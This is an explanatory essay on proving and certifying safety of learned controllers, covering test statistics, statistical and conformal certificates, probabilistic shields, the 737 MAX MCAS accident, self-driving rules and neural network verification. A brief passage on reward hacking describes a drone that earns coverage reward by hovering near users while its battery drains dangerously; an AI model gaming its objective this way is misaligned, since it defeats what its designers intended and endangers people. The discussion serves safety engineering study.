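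Testers can also try to speed up the tests. Butler and Finelli calculated that testing could reach their target in about 1.3 years for a system that receives one input a day, if a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second. This did not help with flight control, which handles ten or more inputs a second. Modern simulation is more promising. If each of 1,000 computers simulated the cart 1,000 times faster than real time, they would cover three billion hours in 125 days. This would give a failure rate for the simulated cart, but someone would still have to show that the real cart behaves the same way.

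A more efficient approach is to test the conditions where failures are likely. Suppose it rains on one run in 10,000, and a tester simulates only rainy runs. About 3,000 runs without a failure support a failure rate of no more than one in 1,000 in the rain, so rain adds at most one failure in ten million runs overall. Random sampling across all weather would take 30 million runs to support the same figure. However, the tester must think to test rain and know how often it occurs.

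Some industries avoid the problem by requiring less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance under which a safety case could never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. A reactor's shutdown system has to act only when something else has gone wrong, so engineers can measure its reliability per demand instead of per hour, and about 30,000 simulated demands without a failure would support the figure. Separate protection systems provide the rest of the plant's safety. Littlewood and Strigini also mention robotic surgery, where human performance is poor enough that a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk.

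Bloomfield and Rushby warn that even to show a failure probability of one in 1,000, testers must draw cases at random from an accurate profile of real use and judge every result correctly. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

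### SMC-ES and certificates from random runs

Statistical certificates for learned policies rely on the same kind of counting. *SMC-ES* uses statistical model checking, in which a program draws random scenarios, each consisting of a starting state and a sequence of disturbances. The program simulates the policy in each scenario and checks whether the policy meets the specification. The resulting certificate guarantees, with confidence of at least 1 − δ, that the policy violates the specification in at most a fraction ε of scenarios. *SMC-ES* sets both δ and ε to 1%.

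The method alternates between training and checking. Training uses an evolutionary strategy, which makes many slightly altered copies of the network's weights, simulates them all and shifts the weights towards the copies that did best. Training starts with a small set of scenarios. The checker then runs the candidate on new random scenarios and adds any that the candidate fails to the training set for the next round. It certifies a candidate only after the candidate passes well over 1,000 scenarios in a row. Because the loop can try many candidates, a bad one has several chances to pass by luck, but this hardly matters because a policy that failed in 1% of scenarios would pass 1,000 in a row only about four times in 100,000.

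The designers tested SMC-ES on simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They first ran the checker on 25 published policies from other methods, to test only whether the robot avoided unsafe states such as a fall, and six passed. SMC-ES then produced certified policies for all the same tasks. On the hardest, a walking humanoid, it certified a minimum score of 12,240, above the best average score of any rival method (11,888). On the Ant task it certified 6,505, well below the best rival's 10,133. On six more tasks, which had a speed limit, it again certified policies with no violations, while each of eight rival methods had violations on at least five. The humanoid task took 16.6 hours on up to 1,000 processors, while other methods need between 5 and 20 hours on a single graphics card.

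The humanoid's certificate allows a fall in one scenario out of 100 and leaves a 1% chance that the true rate is higher, so it does not support the designers' claim that the robot never falls, whatever its starting state. If the cart made one run a minute, a policy with the same certificate could hit the barrier once every 100 minutes on average. At that pace, a limit of one collision in a billion hours would mean one in 60 billion runs. Certifying that limit at the same 99% confidence would take about 276 billion runs without a collision, or nearly nine years on 1,000 processors at one second per run.

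### DEPLOY-RL and the option to abstain

Conformal methods start with a predictor, even an inaccurate one, measure its errors on past cases, and add a margin large enough to cover most of those errors. This works if the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, which roughly means that it was chosen in the same way.

*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to whole policies for industrial plants. The operator first specifies in a "contract" how often each operating condition is expected and how often the policy may fail. In the paper's experiments, 70% of conditions are normal, 30% are stressful, and a policy is unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of conditions. A policy fails when it scores poorly on a weighted mix of broken limits, worst outcomes and recovery time.

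The method then works in four steps:

1. A search program simulates the policy under selected conditions. It favours those that lie close to the boundary between success and failure, that it is uncertain about, and that the contract makes likely.
2. A neural network turns the search results into a predicted risk between 0 and 1.
3. The team repeats this for 500 other policies and uses fresh simulations to establish which of them are unsafe. The error is 1 minus the predicted risk for an unsafe policy and zero for a safe one. The margin *q* is the 451st smallest error, so about 90% of the errors are no larger.
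4. The rule deploys the new policy if its predicted risk plus *q* is at most 0.05, and rejects it if the predicted risk alone is above 0.05. In between, it abstains and leaves the plant to a conventional controller.

With a margin of 0.02, for example, the rule would deploy a policy with a predicted risk of 0.01, abstain at 0.04 and reject at 0.2. Jang and colleagues prove that the probability of deploying an unsafe policy is at most 10%, provided the new policy is exchangeable with the 500 and each step uses separate data.

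The method was tested on a simulated paper mill with 18 sensors and on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant with 52 measured variables. On average, 4.4% of the policies it deployed were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best competing method, and it reached a definite decision on 88.6% of policies. The search took 152 simulations, compared with 185 to 320 for other methods. Without the option to abstain, the share of unsafe deployments rose to 16.4%.

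The proven 10% limit is weaker than it may sound. It applies to the share of all candidates that are both unsafe and deployed. If the rule deployed only half of the candidates, a fifth of those could be unsafe without breaking the guarantee. The limit also describes how the procedure performs over many policies, while an assessor usually has just one to judge. And a policy classed as safe may still fail in one condition out of 20. Such a guarantee could be good enough for a paper mill, where a failure may mean a spoiled batch and a conventional controller is ready to take over. Jang and colleagues say that their method should not replace certification in aviation or medical devices.

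### Changed conditions and retrained policies

Sampling reveals little about conditions that were rare in the sample. If the cart's policy always fails in the rain, and it rains in one of every 2,000 sampled scenarios, the policy still has about a 61% chance of passing 1,000 scenarios in a row. In a month with rain on every fifth run, the cart would hit the barrier on every fifth run, even though the certificate was correct for the weather in the sample.

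Jang and colleagues found that when operating conditions differed from the contract by 10%, the share of deployed policies that were unsafe rose from 4.4% to 7.2%. At a 30% difference it reached 19.4%, and repeated recalibration on recent data brought it down to 9.2%. To prepare for one sort of mismatch, the SMC-ES researchers trained new policies with random noise of about 1% added to the sensors and motors. The humanoid's certified minimum fell to 10,978. The researchers have not yet tried the policies on physical robots.

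Retraining has a more drastic effect, because failure-free hours count only for the weights that produced them. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about bug fixes. A bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, and the only way they saw to gain confidence in a fix was to run the program for a long time afterwards. A thousand units that receive a new policy every three months collect about 2.2 million operating hours per version. Even with no failures, that supports a failure rate of only about 1.4 per million hours, over 1,000 times the limit for a catastrophic failure.

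A certificate based on simulation is easier to renew after retraining, since the SMC-ES checker can run about 1,000 more scenarios on the new weights. With DEPLOY-RL, an engineer who keeps retraining a rejected policy until the rule accepts it has selected that policy because it passed. Jang and colleagues list such selection among the things that invalidate their guarantee.

A proof that covered every braking rate down to the wet-weather one would hold however often it rained. Retraining the controller might call for a new proof, but that wouldn't require collecting millions of test hours again.

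## What a guarantee says and what it leaves out

A proof can replace billions of hours of testing, but only for the exact statement proved. "The cart is safe" is too vague to prove. A guarantee has the form "if the model is right, the system meets the specification", so quoting it without the model and specification leaves out most of its content.

In *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker define the system, the model and the specification behind their guarantee. The system is a trained policy, which gives an action for every state. The model gives the next state for every state and action, and the probability that the hardware misbehaves, for example by ignoring a command or carrying it out twice. The specification names a set of failure states, a number of steps and a limit on the probability of failure. Their program, MOSAIC, computes an upper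 bound on the probability that the controller reaches a failure state within that many steps. They tried it on learned controllers for two standard tasks, balancing a pole on a moving cart and controlling a pendulum.

For the cart and its barrier, such a guarantee might read: "If the cart starts at least 50 metres away at no more than 5 metres per second, and each brake command fails with a probability of 1 in 1,000, then the probability that the cart hits the barrier within 600 steps is at most 1 in a million." A claim about a less reliable brake, or about 601 steps, would need its own proof.

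### Kinds of guarantee

Some guarantees cover a single decision, and others cover a whole trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions in a run. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* illustrates both with a robot that steers by a laser range sensor. A single-decision guarantee might establish that the policy never chooses "forward" when an obstacle is directly ahead, even if the sensor readings are slightly off. Engineers can check this from the network alone, without a model of how the robot moves, and the tools for doing so are the most mature. A trajectory guarantee establishes that the robot never collides with anything from any permitted starting state. According to the survey, a policy can pass the local check at every step and still fail as errors build up. For example, the cart's network might always brake when the barrier is less than 2 metres away,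 but a cart moving at 5 metres per second and slowing by 2 metres per second every second needs 6.25 metres to stop.

Guarantees also differ in how much time they cover. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that a finite horizon could be the length of a mission, the expected life of a battery or the time that a safety procedure takes. A 600-step guarantee for the cart allows it to be a metre from the barrier at full speed on step 600. A guarantee with no time limit rules this out, but it is hard to combine with probabilities. An event that has the same small probability at every step will almost certainly happen eventually, so any limit below 100% on its probability over unlimited time is nearly as strict as a total ban.

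An absolute guarantee allows no violations under the model, while a probabilistic one allows them up to a stated rate. Könighofer and colleagues simulated a delivery drone under both. In the first simulation, a second drone was trying to cause a collision, and the shield kept the delivery drone safe whatever the other one did. In the second, the wind had a 5% chance of pushing the drone off course. The shield blocked any action that would leave the drone unable to keep its risk of hitting a building over the next 20 steps within a set limit. With the limit at zero, the drone took a long detour and earned a lower reward. At 3% or 5%, it flew between the buildings, only slightly further from the walls than a drone without a shield.

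The properties in all these examples are safety properties, which state that something bad never happens. A liveness property states that something good eventually happens, such as the drone reaching its destination. A recording of a flight can prove that the drone broke a safety property, but no finite recording can prove that it broke a liveness property, because the drone might still arrive later. "Reaches its destination within 30 minutes" is therefore a safety property, since a recording of the first 31 minutes can show a violation. A shield can support a liveness goal by keeping the drone out of states from which it could no longer arrive, such as having too little battery.

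Finally, a guarantee may hold during training, in service or both. A proof about a frozen policy covers only service. That is enough for a cart that trains in a simulator, where a collision does no damage, but a cart that trains on a real track also needs a guarantee during training. A shield can operate from the first training step. In the simulation with the hostile drone, the unshielded agent learned to avoid collisions only after having many, while the shielded agent never had one.

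### How small risks add up

Suppose the cart has a 0.1% chance of hitting the barrier at each step, whatever happened before. Its chance of avoiding the barrier for 1,000 steps is 0.999<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 37%, so it has about a 63% chance of a collision. At ten steps a second, 1,000 steps take 100 seconds. To keep the risk over 1,000 steps to 0.1%, the risk per step would have to be about one in a million.

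The per-step failure probability alone does not determine the risk over a whole mission. Suppose instead that one cart in 1,000 has a brake that never works and all the others have perfect brakes. A randomly chosen brake command still has a 0.1% chance of failing, but only one cart in 1,000 ever crashes. An assessor who wants to know the risk of a mission therefore needs a guarantee that covers the whole mission.

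Könighofer and colleagues show how easily a shield can get this wrong. In their thought experiment, an agent moves along a chain of states in four steps. At each step it can take action A, which is safe, or action B, which leads to disaster with a probability of 10% and otherwise moves the agent on as A does. The specification limits the probability of disaster over the four steps to 10%, so a policy that takes B at most once meets it.

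The agent has completed one step and wants to take B. One possible rule allows any action after which the agent could still keep its future risk within the limit. B passes because the agent could take A from then on, which would make its risk from this point exactly 10%. But B passes at every other step for the same reason. If 1,000 agents take B every time, 900 survive the first step, 810 the second, 729 the third and 656 the fourth. By then, about 34% have met with disaster, although the shield approved every action under a limit of 10%.

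The shield could instead allow B only if the agent has not taken it before. This keeps the overall guarantee, but Könighofer and colleagues find such rules conservative and hard to compute, since they restrict an agent because of risks it has already survived. The shield could also ban B altogether, which works in this chain but in other cases would leave the agent with no permitted action. Könighofer and colleagues choose the forward-looking rule and acknowledge its flaw. Their reasoning has some appeal, because an agent that has survived B is in no more danger than one that took A. But a regulator approves a mission before it starts, when all four risks are still ahead.

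Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield, even one with memory, can both enforce a probabilistic limit and leave every safe policy alone. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model in which each action leads to the next state with a stated probability.) In their example, an agent is sent to one of two junctions with equal probability. At each junction it can take a harmless action or one that certainly ends in disaster, and the probability of disaster must not exceed 50%. A policy that chooses the disastrous action at only one junction meets this limit, but a policy that chooses it at both is certain to end in disaster. When an agent at the left junction picks the disastrous action, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done at the right. It must either interfere with a policy that meets the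 limit or risk allowing one that doesn't.

Heck and colleagues construct shields that do keep the overall limit by tracking the agent's history, though these may need large sets of recorded histories before they become permissive. *ProSh* (2025) pairs each state with a budget for the harm the agent may still cause on average. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead ignores past risk to keep the computation manageable, so the agent may reach a state where the guarantee no longer holds. The shield then allows only actions nearly as safe as the safest available. This is a sensible fallback, but a safety case should not present the shield's threshold as the risk of the whole mission.

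### Rewards and specifications

Premise 4 of the argument requires the specification, as well as the model, to match reality closely enough. The reward function that engineers already write to train the policy is a poor specification because it lets the policy trade collisions against speed. The cart made this trade when it stopped closer to the barrier but occasionally crashed. The obvious remedy is a larger penalty for collisions.

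*Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) explains why this fails when accidents have to be very rare. Suppose a car is learning to overtake, and an ordinary attempt scores between −1 and 1 while an accident scores −*r*. Accidents with probability *p* lower the average score by *pr*. This has to outweigh anything that reckless driving gains, so *r* must be much larger than 1/*p*. For an accident rate of one in a billion, *r* must be far above a billion.

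Such a penalty makes learning unstable. The algorithm estimates from a sample of runs how a small change in the weights would affect the average score. The variance of the score, which measures how widely it scatters, is roughly *pr*². With *p* at one in a billion and a penalty of ten billion, the variance is about 100 billion. Just estimating the average score to within about 0.1 would take some ten trillion simulated overtakes. An accident would occur, on average, only about once in a billion attempts. The penalty therefore has no effect in nearly every batch of runs, but outweighs everything else in the rare batch with an accident. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that subtracting a baseline from the score, a standard way to reduce variance, only moves the problem to estimating the baseline.

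They conclude that hard safety constraints belong outside the learning process. In their design, the learned part only sets preferences, such as a target speed, a position in the lane, and which other vehicles to give way to. A conventional planner then chooses the path that best fits these preferences while staying on the road and clear of the predicted paths of other vehicles. Training on selected near-accidents would probably ease the sampling problem, but the policy could still trade safety for speed. A separate constraint rules out any path that violates it, however much faster that path would be.

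A separately written specification may still fail to express what people want. In reward hacking, an agent finds an unintended way to score well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a drone that earns reward for coverage by hovering near users while its battery drains to a dangerous level. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that such an agent often optimises the objective exactly as written, which exposes a mismatch with what its designers meant. A policy can exploit a gap in a specification in the same way. The advantage of a specification is that it can be short and separate from training, so reviewers can examine it without considering how it affects learning.

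### What a correct proof can miss

A cart that stays at its starting point 50 metres from the barrier never touches it, so a controller that brakes at every step satisfies the specification, and the proof takes one line. An engineer can exclude this controller by requiring the cart to eventually come within a metre of the barrier, but "eventually" would allow it to take a year. The engineer can then add a limit of 60 seconds, a limit on deceleration to protect passengers from hard braking, and other requirements as needed.

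Engineers will discover conflicting conditions because no controller can meet all of them. Könighofer and colleagues note that it is impossible to compute a shield when no safe action exists, and that the practical solution is then to lower the safety requirements if possible. Engineers get no such warning when a condition is missing, because leaving one out only makes the proof easier.

Standing still can also be dangerous. A car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway is a serious hazard even though it has not hit anything, and an aeroplane cannot stop in flight. For these systems, a specification that leaves out the task may be unsafe as well as useless.

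### The Boeing 737 MAX

A specification can also require the wrong thing. A well-known recent example from conventional software is the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft's engines were larger than its predecessor's and tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was already high. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down.

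*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigator, the NTSB, describes MCAS as Boeing first delivered it. MCAS activated in manual flight, with the flaps retracted, when either of two sensors gave an angle-of-attack reading above a threshold. The pilots could use switches to stop or reverse the stabiliser's movement, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

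On 29 October 2018, one sensor on Lion Air flight 610 was reading about 20 degrees higher than the other. In the last six minutes, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The crew countered each movement, but only partly countered the last few, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, one sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 read 59 degrees higher than the other, MCAS activated again, and 157 people died.

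In *Correctness by Construction*, a mailing-list message, the software safety engineer Daniels (2020) argues that more software testing would not have found the problem with MCAS, because the software did what its developers had been told to make it do. Boeing had limited MCAS's authority to 0.6 degrees of stabiliser movement, and later to 2.5. As far as Daniels could tell, Boeing validated the requirement by applying 2.5 degrees in a simulator and confirming that a pilot could counteract it. But lowering the nose does not change the reading of a broken sensor, so MCAS could repeat the command until the stabiliser reached its limit. Peter Ladkin replied that Boeing had also changed the conditions for activation without revisiting its hazard analysis.

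This resembles the flaw in the forward-looking shield, because each activation looked acceptable on its own and nobody limited their combined effect. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, Boeing engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activation during development and judged it no worse than a single one. The committee also found that a test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation and had found the result catastrophic. Boeing nevertheless classed the hazard as "major", assuming that pilots would react quickly. The NTSB found that the simulator tests had not included a faulty sensor or the many alarms it would set off. If Boeing had classed the hazard as catastrophic, the FAA's rule against catastrophic single failures would have excluded a design that one bad sensor could trigger.

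A proof that MCAS trims the nose down by 2.5 degrees whenever the reading is too high would not have saved either aircraft, whether or not MCAS met every requirement Boeing set for it. Daniels says that no passenger aircraft has been lost because software implemented its requirements incorrectly, but that several fatal accidents happened because the requirements were unsafe. Another example of unsafe requirements is the Airbus A320 that overran a runway in Warsaw in 1993. If Daniels is right, a proof that code meets its requirements addresses the part of development that already works best.

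Daniels still expects formal methods to help, including in getting requirements right. An engineer could have tried to prove, for the whole aircraft, that the stabiliser never moves further than the pilots can counteract, whatever a single sensor reports. With a realistic model of MCAS, the attempt would have failed and the stuck sensor would have appeared as a counterexample. Someone would still have had to think of checking that property.

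### Collision, pressure and harm in general

Defenders of guarantees can reply that physical hazards are much easier to specify than harm in general. For a pressure vessel, the specification can be that the pressure stays below the rated limit, and for the cart, that *d* stays above zero. Engineers can measure both quantities.

Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that no finite specification can fully capture a concept such as harm. Young treats the true answer to "is this harmful?" as uncertain, measures that uncertainty by its entropy (the amount of information needed to settle the question), and claims that a specification always supplies less. This can't follow from uncertainty alone, because nobody knows in advance whether the cart will hit the barrier, yet "*d* reaches zero" captures that event exactly. The argument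 must therefore depend on harm being ambiguous or varying with context, which is plausible for harm in general but much less so for a collision. Young also favours physical limits, proposing hardware that bounds a machine's speed, force and reach whatever its software does.

The reply works well for the cart and the pressure vessel, but driving among people is a harder test. A year after their paper on overtaking, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). When two cars share a lane, the follower must leave enough room to stop even if the leader brakes as hard as it can. If the follower drives at speed *v*, reacts after time *t* and then brakes at rate *b*, while the leader drives at speed *u* and can brake at rate *B*, a simplified version of the rule requires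 a gap of at least *vt* + *v*²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*B*). With both cars at 30 metres per second, a reaction time of one second, and braking rates of 6 and 8 metres per second squared, the gap is about 49 metres. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalised the RSS rules in a theorem prover and proved that they prevent collisions along the direction of travel.

Even in this simple case, someone has to choose the numbers. If the leader might brake at 10 metres per second squared, the gap grows to 60 metres, and in dense traffic other drivers will move into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warned in 2016 that a car can be too defensive for normal traffic to flow. RSS tries to separate acceptable assertive driving from aggressive driving, and *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) calls this distinction "fundamentally social" because it depends on what a particular society accepts.

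The specification also changes when other people can break the rules. No controller can prevent every collision, since another driver can run into a parked car. RSS would lead to zero accidents if every car followed it. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) explains that in mixed traffic, RSS guarantees that a single car following it won't be held responsible for an accident. This guarantee is weaker for passengers, who can die in a crash that was someone else's fault. It also brings back the kind of concept that the reply was supposed to avoid, because a sensor can measure distance but not responsibility.

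A pedestrian waiting at the kerb could step into the road at any moment. If the specification rules out contact whatever the pedestrian does, a self-driving car has to crawl past everyone standing near the road. To let it drive at normal speed, somebody has to decide how much risk to impose on those people, most of whom never agreed to it.

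## Proving that a trained policy is safe

For a specification as simple as "*d* stays above zero", engineers can try the first option in premise 3, proving that the trained policy itself is safe. A frozen network is a fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear functions, so in principle a program can work out the network's output for every input. There are infinitely many inputs, so the program has to reason about whole ranges at once.

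### A network small enough to check by hand

The most common non-linear function in these networks is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into zero. A network with one input and two ReLUs might compute

*y* = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 1).

Suppose *x* can be anywhere from 0 to 2, and we want to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5. Trying *x* = 0, 0.5, 1 and 2 gives *y* = 0, 0.5, 1 and 1. These are all within the limit, but infinitely many values of *x* remain untested.

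A program can instead compute bounds on the output for the whole input range at once. If *x* lies between 0 and 2, so does ReLU(*x*). Since *x* − 1 lies between −1 and 1, the second ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1. This gives *y* a lower bound of 0 − 1 = −1 and an upper bound of 2 − 0 = 2. These interval bounds are sound, since *y* can't fall outside them, but they don't prove that *y* stays below 1.5. They are too wide because the calculation treats the two ReLUs as independent. For *y* to reach 2, *x* would have to be 2 for the first ReLU and at most 1 for the second.

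The program can get a tighter bound by splitting the range at *x* = 1, where the second ReLU switches on, and keeping each quantity as a formula in *x*. Between 0 and 1, the first ReLU equals *x* and the second equals zero, so *y* = *x*, which is at most 1. Between 1 and 2, *y* = *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1. So *y* never exceeds 1, and the property holds.

Splitting also helps without the formulas, but less efficiently. With plain intervals, a piece of width *w* between 1 and 2 gives an upper bound of 1 + *w* on *y*. Proving *y* ≤ 1.5 therefore takes two pieces in that half of the range, and proving *y* ≤ 1.01 takes 100.

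### Constraint solving

A constraint solver searches for a violation, which for the small network is an *x* between 0 and 2 that makes *y* greater than 1.5. Each ReLU is either on, passing its input through, or off, giving zero. Once the solver fixes the state of both ReLUs, the network is a linear formula. With both on, *y* is 1. With only the first on, *y* equals *x*, which is at most 1. With both off, *x* and *y* are 0. The second cannot be on alone, because *x* would have to be both at most 0 and at least 1. None of the four cases allows a violation, so the property holds. If one did, the solver would return the *x* that caused it, and an engineer could run that *x* through the network to confirm the failure.

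Each ReLU is either on or off, so *n* ReLUs give 2<sup>*n*</sup> cases. For 300 ReLUs that is about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>, far too many to try. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a program that avoids most of them. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving linear constraints, by letting a ReLU's output temporarily fail to match its input while the program adjusts the numbers. The program splits a ReLU into its two cases only after correcting it five times. It then recalculates the range of every quantity, which often fixes other ReLUs as on or off. Splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle all the others.

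No known method is fast for every network. Katz and colleagues prove that the verification problem is NP-complete by showing that a network can encode 3-SAT, a classic hard puzzle. The task in 3-SAT is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "A or B or not C". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − *q*<sub>1</sub> − *q*<sub>2</sub> − *q*<sub>3</sub>) equals 1 when at least one of a clause's three terms is true, and 0 otherwise. A network that adds up these results for *n* clauses can output *n* only if the puzzle has a solution. (A few extra ReLUs keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.) A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output can reach *n* would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, which no known method can do.

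This result concerns the worst case, and a trained controller is usually easier to analyse than one built to encode a puzzle. But the result means that engineers can't be sure in advance that a proof attempt will finish.

### Bound propagation and branch-and-bound

Many current verifiers start with bounds and split cases only when they have to. In linear bound propagation, the verifier encloses each undecided ReLU between two straight lines, a lower and an upper bound, and carries the resulting formulas through the network. The lower line can be any line through the origin with a slope α between 0 and 1. For the small network, this gives *y* ≤ *x* − α(*x* − 1). The bound is 2 with α = 0, 1.5 with α = 0.5, and 1 with α = 1. A good choice of slope therefore proves the property without splitting.

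If the bounds are still too loose, the program divides the problem, either by splitting the input range or by treating a ReLU's on and off states as separate cases. It bounds each part, sets aside those where the property holds, and divides the rest again. This method, called branch-and-bound, ends when the program has proved the property for every part, found a counterexample or run out of time.

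*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 such tools on common hardware. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines branch-and-bound with an automatic search for good slopes and runs on graphics processors. It still failed to answer about 5% of 60,000 questions about image classifiers within 1,000 seconds each, even though the developers had trained those classifiers to be provably robust.

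### The aircraft collision-avoidance networks

Katz and colleagues tried their program on ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid other aircraft. Its designers had computed a table of advisories using dynamic programming, which works backwards from possible outcomes to find the best action in each state. The table took up more than two gigabytes, a problem for certified avionics hardware, so engineers trained 45 networks to imitate it as a possible replacement. Together, the networks needed less than three megabytes. They learned from a table rather than by trial and error, but checking them is the same kind of task as checking a policy from reinforcement learning.

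Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. It scores five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, including these:

| Property | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a fixed limit | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
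| Under similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| If the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 networks | 8 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | Proved for the 1 network tested | 5 hours |
| With a large vertical separation, there is never a strong turn | No answer for the 1 network tested | Timed out |
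| With a large vertical separation and a previous "weak left", the advisory is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | False for the 1 network tested | 11 hours |

They judged the 35 violations of the second property acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat the previous advisory. The violation of the last property was a real disagreement with the table, and they planned to correct it by retraining the network. Verifiers have become much faster since then. The 2026 competition used 186 checks of these networks and allowed 116 seconds for each.

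Each of the ten properties concerns a single decision, so the proofs don't show that an aircraft following the advisories will avoid a collision. Katz and colleagues left that question to future work.

### Following the closed loop

To prove that the cart never hits the barrier, a program has to follow it through many decisions. It starts with the set of permitted starting states, calculates every state the cart could be in one step later, and repeats. If none of these sets touches the barrier within 600 steps, the cart is safe for that long. The exact sets soon become too complicated to handle, so the program encloses each one in a simpler shape, such as a box that gives a range for *d* and a range for *v*. The box must contain every state the cart could be in, and it usually contains some that the cart could never reach.

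This excess builds up. Suppose the cart accelerates and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, and one box covers speeds from 4 to 5 metres per second. Suppose the network brakes in some of the box's states and accelerates in others. A program that stores only the two ranges has to allow for both commands everywhere in the box, so the speeds after one step run from 3.8 to 5.2. If the same thing happens at each of the next nine steps, they run from 2 to 7, even if no real cart would exceed 5. Eventually the box may touch the barrier, and the proof fails although the cart is safe. The program can split the box where the command changes and follow each part separately, but the number of boxes then keeps growing.

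Sometimes the program can extend the proof to unlimited time by finding a fixed point. If every state reachable at the next step is already in the current set, no later step can lead outside it. But the program may never find a fixed point. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* notes that exact reachability is undecidable for sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching, so no program can determine in every case whether such a system can reach a given state. Practical tools therefore overestimate the reachable states, and a failed proof does not show that the policy is unsafe.

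### Collisions in the closed loop

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from every possible near-collision, in which the aircraft were less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation. They went back one second at a time to see whether the encounter could have begun with the intruder outside the system's range of about 18.5 kilometres. They rounded positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks, which made the number of possible inputs finite. The program could then run the network on each input instead of analysing the inside of the networks.

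Bak and Tran assumed favourable conditions, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed every advisory at once, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed. Even so, the search usually found a collision in less than a minute. When they replayed such cases with the original networks and no rounding, the aircraft still collided. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of a faster intruder approaching from behind when the system commanded a turn that took it back in. In another, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder wrapped around from −180 to 180 degrees.

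These findings don't contradict the 2017 proofs, because a network can satisfy a requirement to advise a turn even if the turn leads into the intruder's path.

Random simulation missed collisions that the backward search found. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters, the number used in earlier evaluations of ACAS Xu. They found an average of 17 collisions per batch when both aircraft flew at the same altitude. When the aircraft began at different altitudes and were closing vertically, the average was 0.07, so most batches had none. In those runs, the system's own aircraft never flew faster than 343 feet per second in a collision, whereas the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

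They did prove that the version with rounded inputs is safe, under their assumptions, for a narrower range in which the system's own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 3.7 million cases and about 32 minutes. It doesn't cover the original networks, so a manufacturer relying on it would have to build the rounding into the aircraft. The networks were also an early prototype, so the collisions aren't direct evidence about any version in service. But this example does show that an assessor shouldn't accept a list of proven single-decision properties as a proof of safety.

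### Barrier and Lyapunov certificates

A certificate makes it unnecessary to follow the system step by step. To prove safety, engineers look for a barrier function, which assigns a number *B* to every state and has three properties:

1. *B* is positive in every permitted starting state.
2. *B* is zero or negative in every unsafe state.
3. If *B* is positive now, it is still positive after the policy's next step.

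The system starts with *B* positive, and by the third property *B* stays positive after every step. By the second property, no state with a positive *B* is unsafe, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. This proof covers unlimited time but requires calculating only one step ahead.

For the cart, a natural choice is *B* = *d* − *v*²/2*b*, the distance that would be left after an emergency stop. With *b* at 2 metres per second squared, a cart that starts 50 metres away at 5 metres per second has *B* = 43.75. If the cart touches the barrier, *d* is zero and *B* can't be positive. A step of braking leaves *B* unchanged, because the cart's stopping distance shrinks by exactly the distance it travels. A step of acceleration lowers *B*. The third property therefore holds if the network brakes in every state where accelerating would bring *B* down to zero or below. That is a question about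 a single decision, which a network verifier can answer. (Barrier functions can also correct a policy's commands at run time.)

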